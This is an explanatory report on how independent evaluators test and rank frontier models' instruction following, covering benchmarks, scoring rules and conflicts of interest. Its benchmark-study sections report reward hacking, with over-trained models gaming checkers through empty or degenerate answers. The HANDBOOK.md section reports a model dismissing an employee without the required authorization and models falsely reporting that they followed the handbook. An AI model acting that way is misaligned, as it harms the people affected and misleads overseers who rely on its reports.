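# Independent tests of instruction following and multi-step problem solving in frontier AI models, compared with leaderboard rankings

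## Who tests frontier models independently, and how are answers scored?

Several organisations test and rank frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time, and the same model can rank near the top of one list and far down another. In early November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was third on the company Artificial Analysis's index and 36th on Arena's text leaderboard. The index averages results from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Arena is a website where visitors ask their own questions, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

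Much of the testing concerns instruction following and multi-step problem solving. Instruction following means doing what a prompt asks, including keeping to its limits on content, form and conduct. A model can fail at this even when it knows the subject well. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, gives everyday examples, such as asking for a summary in three sentences, for more relaxed wording, or for a reply that uses one particular word and leaves out another. A user may well make all these requests together.

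Multi-step problem solving means completing a task in which later steps depend on earlier ones. To split the cost of a holiday among five friends, for example, someone has to convert the foreign bills, avoid charging two people for nights they missed, subtract what each person has already paid, and work out who owes whom. A wrong exchange rate at the start makes every later figure wrong, even if the rest of the arithmetic is correct.

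### The evaluators

An independent evaluator tests models it did not build, though it may take money from the companies that built them. The best-known evaluators are businesses, non-profits and government bodies.

| Evaluator | What it is | What it runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis | Company in San Francisco | An index of nine benchmarks, plus many separate tests |
| Ai2 | Non-profit institute, which also trains open models of its own | IFBench, a test of instruction following |
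| Scale AI | Data-labelling and AI services company | The SEAL leaderboards, which draw on expert-written tests |
| Surge AI | Data-labelling company | Tests of professional work, such as ComplexConstraints (instructions) and DAYJOB (long assignments in law, tax, finance and healthcare) |
| Epoch AI | Research institute | FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and a public database of results |
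| METR | Non-profit | Long tasks, mostly in software, graded by how much time a skilled person needs for them |
| LiveBench | Project of academics and the company Abacus.AI | Regularly renewed questions with checkable answers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Office in the Department of Commerce | Security tests and comparisons of American and foreign models |
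| Arena | Company, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena | Leaderboards built mainly from visitors' votes |

People often quote benchmark scores from an organisation that didn't write the benchmark. Ai2 wrote IFBench, for example, and Artificial Analysis runs it on new models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis also runs two other companies' benchmarks for its index: AutomationBench, from the software firm Zapier, and GDP.pdf, Surge AI's set of questions about long professional documents. Surge AI posts separate GDP.pdf scores on its rankings page, *Benchmarks*. The two sets of scores may differ because each tester has to decide how to give a PDF to a model. Artificial Analysis sends every model the text extracted from every page, and adds pictures of the pages only for models that accept images.

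### Three ways to score an answer

Suppose a user asks for a summary of at most 100 words, and a model writes a good one that is 112 words long. A program that counts words fails it. A judge with a list of points the summary should cover may pass it on every point. A voter comparing it with a stiff 95-word version may well prefer the longer one. All three verdicts are reasonable, and each scoring method is used in some ranking.

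Programs do the strictest checking. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, and a suite of tests then passes or fails the result. In AutomationBench-AA, the version that Artificial Analysis runs, models do office tasks in simulated copies of Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and other products, and a program then inspects the final state of those apps. It checks objectives, which the model has to make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and which the model must not break. A model that completes three of four objectives gets 75% for the task, or zero if it also breaks a guardrail, for example by deleting a customer record it should have left alone.

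A program of this kind costs little to run and always gives the same result for the same answer. But it finds only the faults it was written to check for. A word counter, for example, will pass 100 words of nonsense if the task asked for 100 words.

When the quality of an answer depends on its content, evaluators write a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge uses to mark the answer. The judge may be a human expert or, as in the rubric-based parts of the Artificial Analysis index, another language model (an LLM judge). GDP.pdf has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task, and Artificial Analysis gives credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion, which is called all-pass scoring. Under this rule, a model that met each criterion 95% of the time would pass only about half of tasks with 13 criteria, if its misses were independent of one another.

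An LLM judge can assess whether an argument holds together or a memo covers the right risks, which a word counter can't do. The errors it misses depend partly on the material it is given. AA-Briefcase, the most heavily weighted test of office work in the index, has models produce business documents from large sets of source files. The LLM judge that marks the rubric receives the finished documents but not the sources they cite, and Artificial Analysis instructs it to accept any citation that is present, specific and well formed. A wrong figure with such a citation can therefore pass unless another criterion catches it. LLM judges may also favour answers from their own model family. To reduce that bias, Artificial Analysis divides the marking among three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and always assigns the same criterion to the same judge so that models stay comparable.

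Voting needs neither an answer key nor a rubric. *LMArena*, Zhang's company profile for Contrary Research, describes how a visitor types a prompt, reads two answers from unnamed models, votes, and only then learns which models wrote them. A statistical formula turns the votes into a score for each model. Votes can show whether an answer suited the person who asked, even on questions that no benchmark author would have thought of, but they can't show errors the voter failed to notice. In January, The Next Web (2026) described this as the difference between what people prefer and what is factually correct.

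Other tests use experts or language models instead of casual visitors to compare pairs of answers. On Surge AI's Antidote leaderboard, doctors, lawyers and engineers judge the answers, checking citations and running code. Professional writers judge its Hemingway-bench. In AA-Briefcase, language models compare submissions for depth of analysis and for presentation, and Artificial Analysis combines the outcome with the rubric results. All of these produce an "Elo" score, a rating of the kind used in chess, so readers can't tell from the name who compared the answers.

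### Why one model has several scores

Models do not give the same answer every time, so evaluators have to settle how many attempts count. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt, averaged over repeats where there are any:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Here k is the total number of attempts across all tasks and repeats, and pᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 if it fails. On GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis has each model try all 100 tasks five times, so k is 500, and a model with 270 successes scores 54%. Averaging over the repeats reduces the effect of luck, whereas counting only the best of five attempts would give the model extra chances to succeed at each task.

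For longer tasks the score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its actions and limits its turns. (A turn is one round in which the model acts and receives the result.) In AA-Briefcase the harness is Stirrup, which Artificial Analysis wrote and published. It gives the model:

- a sealed computer with no internet access
- one tool for running commands and code, each command limited to 20 minutes
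- a tool for viewing images, if the model can process them
- up to 500 turns per task
- one command for handing in the work and another for giving up

AutomationBench-AA stops each task at 50 turns, so a model that would have finished on turn 60 is scored as not having finished. A harness that allowed more turns would have given the same model a different result.

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers. More thinking usually costs more and takes longer, and it often helps on hard problems, so leaderboards tend to print the setting after the model's name. Surge AI's rankings, for example, list "GPT 6.2 Astra (Max)", "Gemini 4 Neon (High)" and "Claude Opus 5.5 (Adaptive/Max)". Each developer names its own settings, so Google's "High" and OpenAI's "Max" don't share a common scale.

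So one model can also take up several lines of a table. Hemingway-bench lists Claude Opus 4.8 twice, once labeled "Adaptive/Default" with a score of 1044 and once unlabeled with a score of 1038. The 95% confidence intervals (1026 to 1061 and 1021 to 1055) overlap almost entirely, so the gap is no evidence that the two entries differ in quality. Claude Opus 4.7 is still listed between them, and the rank of every model below them counts Opus 4.8 twice.

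These choices also separate a developer's own scores from independent ones. A company that launches a model usually publishes results that it measured itself. It picks the benchmarks, the harness, the effort and the number of attempts, and it has an incentive to pick ones that suit its model. Artificial Analysis makes most of those decisions itself and tests all models with the same prompts and the same marking. However, it uses the developer's recommended temperature (a setting for how random the output is) where there is one, and it lets a reasoning model write up to the maximum length that its developer states. A shared harness may also fit one model better than another, and a developer can fairly object that customers will use its model with other tools.

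### How independent are they?

Arena has the most direct financial tie to the companies it ranks. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. That September, then called LMArena, it began selling AI Evaluations, which gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models fare with its users. In June 2026 its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualised revenue, a recent pace scaled up to a year, had passed $100 million. Customers pay for what they use, as The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) points out, so the income does not recur as a subscription would. *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, describes evaluation campaigns priced by the number of votes and prompts consumed. In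 October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Arena's main customers are the developers themselves. Zhang names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and says they use Arena for confidential tests of unreleased models, among other things. Arena shows these models to visitors under codenames, and by April 2025 it had counted more than 300 pre-release tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of two million votes, objected that only a small group of developers could try out many variants in private and publish the best.

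Arena has responded with public commitments. When it launched the paid service, LMArena promised to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", keep the leaderboard free, and keep publishing key datasets. Arena's rules, updated in April 2026, require a developer to confirm in writing that the model it submitted before release is identical to the one it will release. If the model is not public within two weeks of its score, Arena takes the score down.

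Outsiders can only partly verify these promises. In January 2026, LMArena reported 50 million votes since the previous May and 145,000 published comparisons, about 0.3% as many. Even if the leaderboard treats all developers equally, those who pay have an advantage before they reach it because they get more of the feedback it measures.

Surge AI and Scale AI have a different conflict of interest. Both sell developers human-made data and expert labour for post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model's behaviour. Angelopoulos has said that Arena competes with them "for the same dollar", according to The Next Web. A firm that supplies both training data and tests may unintentionally favour models that have learned from its data. It also benefits when its tests are hard, because low scores, such as the best model's 15.6% on DAYJOB: Tax, give developers a reason to buy more expert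 data. Surge AI defends its rankings by citing the quality of its graders, and contrasts them with leaderboards that reward answers "that convince you in two seconds". That is a good reply to the charge of careless marking, but it doesn't address the commercial conflict. Scale AI also has a conflict through its ownership, since Meta, which builds frontier models, paid $14.8 billion for 49% of the company in June 2025, according to Zhang.

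Artificial Analysis names Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Andrew Ng and Adam D'Angelo as backers. According to the podcast Latent Space, Friedman and Gross gave the company its seed funding. Both went to work on AI at Meta in 2025, and D'Angelo has served on OpenAI's board. None of this shows that anyone has influenced a score. The company's defence is that it publishes its prompts, marking rules and limitations, and that anyone with the money can repeat the tests whose tasks are public.

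Epoch AI also does commissioned work, including FrontierMath for OpenAI. Before it accepts a project, it asks whether it can release the work publicly and whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. It makes exceptions to public release, for instance when it advises governments on sensitive topics. METR and the two government institutes can test a released model like any other customer, but they generally depend on the developer for access to a model before release or with its safeguards off.

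## How is instruction following tested when a program can check the answer?

A verifiable constraint is one that a short program can check without judgement, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. "Write in a funny tone" doesn't qualify, because two readers can disagree about what is funny. IFEval is the best-known test of whether models follow verifiable constraints, and most developers report a score on it.

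### IFEval

Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced IFEval in November 2023, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It uses 25 types of verifiable constraint, such as using or avoiding certain words, writing a set number of paragraphs, answering in a given language, using only lower case, and producing JSON (a data format that other software can read). The researchers attached one to three of these at random to simple requests such as "write an essay". They used a language model to remove impossible combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to vary the phrasing. They then checked every prompt by hand and ended up with 541.

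Suppose a prompt of this kind asks for a thank-you note to a neighbour who watered the plants. The note must have at most 40 words, contain no commas, and end with the exact phrase "See you on Sunday." A model writes four lines. The first is "Sure, here it is:", the next two thank the neighbour in 14 words without a comma, and the last is the closing phrase in bold. Models mark bold text with two asterisks on each side, so the answer ends in asterisks.

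IFEval checks an answer in two ways. The strict check tests the answer as written. The loose check tests the original and seven edited versions, made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. A constraint passes the loose check if at least one version satisfies it.

| Constraint | Strict check | Loose check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 40 words | Pass (22 words) | Pass |
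| No commas | Fail (comma in "Sure, here it is:") | Pass without the first line |
| Ends with "See you on Sunday." | Fail (asterisks come last) | Pass without the asterisks |
| Constraints met | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Whole prompt | Fail | Pass |

Most neighbours would be happy with this note, so the loose result seems fairer here. But the loose check also passes some responses that break an instruction. If the note had 44 words, with four in its last line, dropping that line would bring it within the limit. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the loose score to supplement the strict one.

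The last two rows of the table are for two more ways of counting. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that a model meets. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which it meets every constraint, so it is a form of all-pass scoring. Under the strict check, GPT-4 scored 84% at the instruction level and 77% at the prompt level in 2023. Google's much smaller PaLM 2 S scored 56% and 43%.

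Prompt-level scores are lower because every extra constraint is another chance to fail. If a model meets each constraint with probability p, and its failures are independent of one another, then

P(all n constraints met) = pⁿ

If p = 0.9 and a prompt has three constraints, the probability of meeting all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%. So a model that fails about a quarter of such prompts may still meet 90% of the individual constraints.

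Real failures are rarely independent. One constraint can make another harder to meet, as when a ban on commas makes a long list harder to write, and this lowers the joint success rate below the formula's. But if some prompts are hard in every respect, failures are concentrated in the same answers and the joint rate is higher than the formula's.

### IFBench and overfitting

By 2025 IFEval was close to saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best models. Even some very small models, with two billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored above 80%. Models had become good either at following constraints in general or just at the 25 types in IFEval. There was some reason to suspect the latter, since the technical report on one large model, Nemotron-4 340B, describes making training data from IFEval's list of types.

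To find out, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench from 58 new constraints. They gathered some from people who use language models and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They attached most of the constraints to unpublished requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had people check that each pairing made sense. IFBench has 300 prompts with at most two constraints each. Among the constraints are:

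- keep the answer between a minimum and a maximum number of words
- fill in an exact template
- write two statements for every question
- include at least ten palindromes of five or more letters
- start each word with the next letter of the alphabet

Models that did well on IFEval did far worse here. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models in early 2025, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning they had learned to follow its particular constraints rather than instructions in general.

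That may well be right, but the drop alone doesn't prove it, because the researchers also chose the new constraints to be difficult. A person who can easily write 400 words on request would struggle to use only words whose length is a prime number.

One of their training experiments gives cleaner evidence. They trained a model on IFEval's constraint types but with different numbers. For "at most N sentences", for example, N was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. This model scored consistently lower on IFEval than one trained on the test's range. Both models took the same test, so the gap can't be due to its difficulty. The first model had partly learned the numbers along with the rule.

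### What happens when the checker does the training

A program that can grade answers can also be used to train a model, by a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Pyatkin and colleagues did it in this way:

1. They took requests from a public training set and added up to six constraints to each. The constraints came from IFEval and from IFTrain, a set of 29 new ones that don't appear in IFBench.
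2. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt.
3. A program checked every constraint and gave each answer a reward.
4. The training algorithm made answers with high rewards more likely and answers with low rewards less likely.

Most runs used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, and 2,000 training steps took about a day on eight processors. The table gives the results for Tülu 3 8B, an open model from Ai2. Training started from a version that had been through two earlier stages. AlpacaEval 2 tests general helpfulness by having a language model compare answers.

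| Test | Before | Trained on the checks | Trained on the checks and a quality score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The model improved on constraints it had never practised, so some of the skill carries over. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with fewer, even though the test prompts have at most three. How much carries over depends on the training run. In one comparison, the researchers trained the same model on the same prompts in two ways, by reinforcement learning and from pairs of good and bad answers. Reinforcement learning was ahead by ten points on IFEval but by only about one on IFBench.

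The fall on AlpacaEval 2 suggests that the training can lower the quality of answers. When GPT-4.1 rated answers to the prompts with the constraints removed, it gave higher marks to the model from before the training. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, and required at least 972 words, certain keywords and some highlighted text. An over-trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and did not address the question about prices.

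Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a quality score. An answer that met a constraint gained a bonus if a second model rated it highly, and lost half a point otherwise. The last column shows that helpfulness nearly recovered, but most of the gain on IFBench disappeared.

In October 2026, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues at AI21 Labs reported the same problem in a different model in *LIFT*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, and its IFBench score rose from 27% to 43% in 180 steps. Over the same steps, its score fell by 1.8 points on AdvancedIF, where experts write the criteria, and by 0.8 points on ComplexBench, another set of human-written instructions.

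Those falls are small, and the answers themselves are stronger evidence. The median answer length dropped from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of answers both had fewer than 30 words and earned a high reward. When asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appears more than four times, the model answered "China". This earned full marks because the program checked only for repetition.

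Goldstein and colleagues wanted a test in which a model can't ignore the task. Their LIFT-Bench has 784 requests to write a document on a given topic, most of which include an outline. Each constraint usually applies to one section. A program checks some constraints, such as the language or the number of times a word appears, and an LLM judge checks whether the section covers what the prompt asked for.

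When the same Qwen model was trained on matching data, its median answer stayed between 389 and 534 words, and none of the sampled answers was both very short and highly rewarded. Its score on AdvancedIF rose by 0.9 points. The topics differed from those in IFTrain, so content checks may not explain the whole difference, although training on a version with IFEval-style prompts also went well. The judge is a weak point, since it passed 45 of 78 answers that people had marked as failing.

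### Has IFBench saturated?

Artificial Analysis added IFBench to its index in 2025. According to its methodology, it runs 294 prompts five times each (1,470 answers per model) and reports pass@1. Liquid AI, which develops small models, instead runs all 300 prompts and publishes the loose score, so the same model may have two different IFBench scores.

In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 at medium effort led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%. The 0.4-point lead is equivalent to about one of the test's 294 prompts.

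Whether a benchmark with scores like these has saturated depends on how one defines saturation. In a May 2026 interview published by Ai2, Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis said that most tests in the index saturate within about six months. Ai2 added that IFBench had not. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from the index "due to saturation", though it still runs the test on new models.

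The May article was about room for improvement. The best model was 17 points short of a perfect score. Jackson pointed out that new frontier models did not always do well, and some leading models still scored below 60%. In June the question was whether IFBench distinguished frontier models well enough to stay in an index of general capability. Its scores varied widely, but this did not help much because they clustered by developer and did not follow the order of the index. The leading xAI, Google and OpenAI models that Ai2 listed all scored between 74% and 83%.

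Both statements are therefore defensible. The top score has risen by only 0.4 points since May, which fits the June decision better. The rise may be small because the last sixth of the test contains faulty prompts or checks, or simply because developers have been working on other things. According to Jackson, they have a reason to do so, because training in coding and tool use tends to help with many other tasks, while gains in instruction following are narrower.

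### Small changes to the prompt

Even a nearly saturated test can still be useful under a stricter passing rule. In December 2025, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, went back to IFEval and gave each of its 541 prompts nine close relatives, or "cousin prompts". If the original asked for a blog post about sleep of at least 400 words, a cousin might:

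- say the same thing in other words
- add a harmless extra request, such as a blank line between paragraphs
- change the requirement slightly, for example to around 450 words

There were three cousins of each kind. The researchers' measure, reliable@10, gives credit only if a model passes the original and all nine cousins. They tested 46 models with it. The best was GPT-5, which also did best on the original prompts:

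| What GPT-5 had to pass | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Original prompt | 95.9% |
| Original and three rephrasings | 90.4% |
| Original and three versions with an extra request | 86.5% |
| Original and three versions with a changed requirement or task | 88.7% |
| All ten | 78.4% |

The researchers report an overall drop of 18.3%, which is relative to the original score and equals 17.5 percentage points. The smallest model they tested, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58% to 22%, the largest relative drop (61.8%).

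Some drop is expected, because any model that sometimes fails will do worse when it has to succeed ten times. If failures were independent, a model that passes 95.9% of single prompts would pass all ten in a group only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures must be concentrated in certain groups.

The rephrasings are the most telling because they change only the wording, and GPT-5's score still drops by more than five points. The other cousins often set a slightly harder task. For example, "around 450 words" allows a narrower range of lengths than "at least 400".

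The stricter rule also changed the order of the models. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among 26 open models on the original prompts but seventh on reliable@10. In a pilot with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues varied only the word limit, in steps of ten from 50 to 800. Going from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many prompts fail, which a single score on the original prompts would not show.

Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025) wrote 20 new prompts instead for *When Models Can't Follow*. On 14 October 2025, they tested 256 models on them through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. The overall pass rate was 43.7%. One model passed all 20 prompts and ten passed none. For the hardest prompt, models had to remove the vowels from a garbled phrase, remove the spaces, reverse the rest, add a hyphen after every third character and put it all in lower case. Only 2.7%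 of models got it right.

The study is a poor guide to instruction following in general. Ten of its 20 prompts only ask the model to copy a given text, and two more already contain the finished answer. A third of the models failed to repeat the number 10007, so the set-up probably caused some of the failures. For example, the researchers stopped each answer after ten seconds, and many models that reason before answering need longer. Some published figures also conflict. The pass rate for the prompt that asks for a sorted list in JSON is 14.8% in the text and 5.5% in a table.

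### Do odd constraints predict ordinary obedience?

Pyatkin and colleagues admit that their constraints can seem contrived, because they could only use ones that a program can check. Few people need an answer with ten palindromes in it, for example. Ai2 defends the constraints by arguing that missing just one of several demands can spoil an answer. Other constraints are ordinary. A company that feeds a model's output into other software needs the exact template or table it asked for, and a model that gets these wrong in a test will probably get them wrong in actual use.

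Failures on the stranger constraints are harder to interpret. The samples on Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page include a mathematical proof that must contain two statements for every question, and a multiple-choice question about air pollution that must come with the palindromes. A model that generally follows instructions may still fail these because it lacks a particular skill. Language models process text in chunks that are often several letters long, which makes it hard for them to count letters or spell backwards. In the test by Young and colleagues, models passed prompts that required this sort of work only 12% of the time.

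An IFBench score can be a poor measure of what a user would want. One prompt asks how many solutions an equation has under three sets of conditions, and requires quotations nested three deep. The answer shown by Stanford AIMS Lab works through the mathematics and gets the first part right, with 1,771 solutions, but fails because it contains no nested quotations. Goldstein and colleagues gave the same prompt to their over-trained Qwen model, which passed with a long string of quotation marks and rising numbers that included no solution.

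The checker can even be wrong about whether an answer meets the constraint. Another answer on the Stanford page passed the same requirement with quotations that a reader would say were nested only two deep, perhaps because the program counted apostrophes as quotation marks.

The training results are the most direct evidence on whether the skills go together. IFTrain raised Qwen's IFBench score by 16 points without helping it on the expert-written instructions of AdvancedIF. Training on LIFT's documents raised its LIFT-Bench score by 40 points and its IFBench score by less than one point. In this model, getting better at one kind of instruction did little for the other. But this is only one small model, and training on a narrow set of tasks can separate skills that usually develop together. Among models not trained for a particular test, those that handle odd constraints well may still tend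 to follow other instructions better.

Scores also depend on whether a constraint covers the whole answer or only one section. IFBench's constraints apply to the whole answer, but people who ask for a long document often want something specific in one part of it. On LIFT-Bench, GPT-5.5 averaged 96% when each constraint belonged to a section and 71% when the constraints covered the whole text. It ranked first of nine models on the sectioned tasks and fifth on the whole-text tasks. The number of constraints doesn't explain the gap in scores, because nearly all the models also did worse on whole-text tasks when only prompts with ten constraints or fewer were compared. A user who wants section two in German and a table in section four would learn little from a model's IFBench score.

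## How is instruction following tested when a judge must read the answer?

Some instructions need a rubric and a judge, usually an LLM, because a program can't reliably check whether an answer follows them. Suppose a user planning a dinner mentions that their girlfriend has a nut allergy, and a few messages later asks for dessert recipes. A program that searched the recipes for the word "nuts" would miss marzipan and reject a cake labelled "contains no nuts". It is also hard to write a program that checks tone, such as whether an apology sounds sincere, or relevance, such as whether a memo covers what the boss asked about.

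### Instructions from earlier in a conversation

The dessert request comes from MultiChallenge. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, collected 273 conversations of up to ten turns at Scale AI. Language models drafted the conversations and people edited them. The model under test has to write the next reply, and each conversation tests one of these skills:

- **Instruction retention (69 conversations).** The user sets a rule at the start, such as no films rated 15 or 18 for a children's festival, and the model has to keep to it.
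- **Inference memory (113).** The model has to use an earlier detail, such as the allergy, without a reminder.
- **Versioned editing (41).** After several rounds of changes, the user goes back to an earlier draft of a schedule or an email.
- **Self-coherence (50).** The model has to stand by what it said before. In one case it has explained that an e-reader needs registering after it connects to Wi-Fi. The user then suggests that only choosing a book is left, and most models agree.

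The best model in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 41.4% of the conversations. Longer conversations were no harder than short ones, so the difficulty probably lies in seeing which earlier detail matters. The scores are also low because the researchers kept only conversations that at least three of six leading models failed. These scores are now out of date. In a 2026 experiment by Surge AI, Qwen3-4B, a very small open model, scored 41.1% before any extra training.

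A company that builds a chatbot usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see. For example, an airline might tell its assistant to stay formal and never discuss rivals' fares. If a passenger then asks for a jokey comparison of ticket prices, the assistant has to follow the airline's rules and still be as helpful as it can.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, tested three instruction-following skills. Of its 1,645 dialogues, 507 depend on a system prompt, 736 on instructions carried over from earlier turns, and 402 on a single request with at least six instructions. Experts hired through Surge AI wrote all the prompts, each with a rubric of up to 20 criteria, and OpenAI's o3-mini was the LLM judge. In November 2025, GPT-5 had the highest average, 77.9%. It passed 87% of the single requests but only 73% to 74% of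 the other two kinds.

### Constraints that depend on one another

Surge AI argues that leading models have since largely mastered the simple, independent constraints in AdvancedIF. Its own test, ComplexConstraints, has 75 prompts based on everyday professional work. In one, the owner of an Indian restaurant needs a weekly staff schedule. Each shift needs staff who speak the right languages, every night needs a dishwasher, new employees need extra colleagues working with them, and each person has certain days off. These rules interact, so moving one waiter to Tuesday can break a rule about Friday.

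Other prompts include constraints that apply only under certain conditions, or that a competent person would know without being told. For example, if some of the restaurant's staff avoid pork for religious reasons, the user shouldn't have to add that they can't prepare it. Someone could write code to check the restaurant's schedule, but that code wouldn't work for the next prompt, in which a film producer needs a calm memo that covers a COVID outbreak without naming the sick crew members.

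Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, explain how experts at Surge AI wrote the 1,559 criteria, about 21 per prompt:

1. The expert reads several models' answers and restates what the user wants and why.
2. The expert drafts a criterion, marks a reference answer by hand, and checks that the LLM judge agrees.
3. If the judge disagrees, the expert looks for an ambiguity and rewrites the criterion.
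4. The expert edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too.

These checks find problems that are easy to overlook. For example, one criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge failed a poem for the words "his heart". The expert then defined alliteration as repeating the initial consonant sounds of stressed syllables.

In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the top score, 40.4%. By late November, Gemini 4 Hydrogen led with 73.7%, and the next five models on Surge AI's list were within four points of it.

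### Rules in a long document

*GDP.pdf* asks questions about professional documents. It is a less obvious test of instruction following, but the model has to go by the document even where its general knowledge suggests a different answer. Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe a manufacturing question about drilling holes in a titanium alloy pipe. The document advises against brad-point bits for this job, yet every model recommended them, since they are a reasonable choice for drilling in general.

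In another task, the user asks for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave, in order. A footnote to the table changes Mastercard's date and takes it out of the top five. Most models ignored the footnote and gave a tidy list in the wrong order.

Professionals in ten fields wrote the 100 questions, and Surge AI kept only those on which at least two leading models made a serious mistake. The best score in Surge AI's own run rose from 30.7% in July 2026 to 56.4% in late November. Artificial Analysis warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Surge AI's, because it prepares the documents differently and uses a different judge.

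HANDBOOK.md Agents tests whether a model obeys a long document while working with email, Slack, calendars and spreadsheets. According to *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), the test has 824 criteria and 65 simulated companies, each with its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages. A typical instruction is to deal with the day's unread emails by following the handbook.

In a task published by Surge AI, the model is an assistant in a university's HR department. A vice-president emails an order to dismiss an employee at once. The handbook says "Do not initiate involuntary offboarding without written authorization", which only the HR director or the employee relations specialist can give. Neither has done so. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in all three attempts. In one, it searched for the authorization, found none and went ahead anyway, cutting off the employee's access and announcing the departure on Slack.

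Other models found the right rule and then got the facts wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 looked into a $7,500 expense that needed a manager's approval, mistook the junior analyst who had incurred it for the finance controller, and cleared it. In nearly every failed run, the model ended by reporting that it had followed the handbook.

HANDBOOK.md uses a program rather than an LLM judge to score models. The model's actions leave traces in the simulated company, so the program can check whether the model opened the right ticket and whether it sent an email that the handbook forbids. The best score was about 22% when Surge AI introduced the test, 36.2% in July and 52.3% in late November.

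### All-pass scoring and partial credit

All these tests give credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion. For example, a rubric that He and colleagues published has seven criteria for a user's request for a revised list of hikes in the Ozarks. The answer meets six of them and still fails. It has the right number of hikes in the right order, replaces the two trails it should replace, and gives every time in the right format, but the trail names are only in bold, when they should also be in italics and underlined.

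As with verifiable constraints, the chances of meeting each criterion multiply, so a longer rubric is harder to pass. ComplexConstraints prompts have about 21 criteria each, compared with 13 for GDP.pdf tasks. If failures were independent, a model that meets each criterion 95% of the time would pass about half of the GDP.pdf tasks but only 34% of the ComplexConstraints prompts. A lower score on ComplexConstraints therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is worse at that kind of work.

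The rule also magnifies small improvements. Under the same assumption, when the ComplexConstraints score rose from 40.4% to 73.7%, the share of criteria met rose from about 96% to 98.5%.

Partial credit can reverse the order of two models. Suppose both attempt ten tasks with ten criteria each:

| | Tasks with every criterion met | Criteria met on each other task | All-pass score | Average share of criteria met |
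| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0 | 9 of 10 | 0% | 90% |
| Model B | 6 | 5 of 10 | 60% | 80% |

Model A is better for someone who will check and correct every answer anyway. Someone who wants to use answers without checking them would prefer Model B, although four of its ten answers are bad.

Real scores also depend on the scoring rule. When Surge AI introduced HANDBOOK.md, the leading models scored 20% to 22%, but their scores ranged from about 32% to 48% when it allowed one missed criterion per task. Evidently, some models had failed by a single criterion much more often than others.

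Artificial Analysis publishes both figures for GDP.pdf and uses the all-pass score as its headline figure. Important and trivial criteria count equally in both, so an answer that leaves out the underlining loses as much as one that leaves out a hike.

### How often is the judge right?

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues compared an LLM judge with trained human raters. When the judge read the whole conversation and a general description of what counted as a pass, it agreed with the raters on only about 37% of answers. It probably overlooked the same things as the models it was marking. For example, if a user mentions a nut allergy and later asks for a dessert recipe, a judge that doesn't connect the two will pass a recipe with almonds.

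The researchers therefore had people write one yes-or-no question for each conversation. For the dessert conversation, the question is "does any of the dessert recipes suggested in this response contain any nuts?" The judge receives only this question and the final reply, so it no longer has to identify the allergy. Agreement rose to about 94%.

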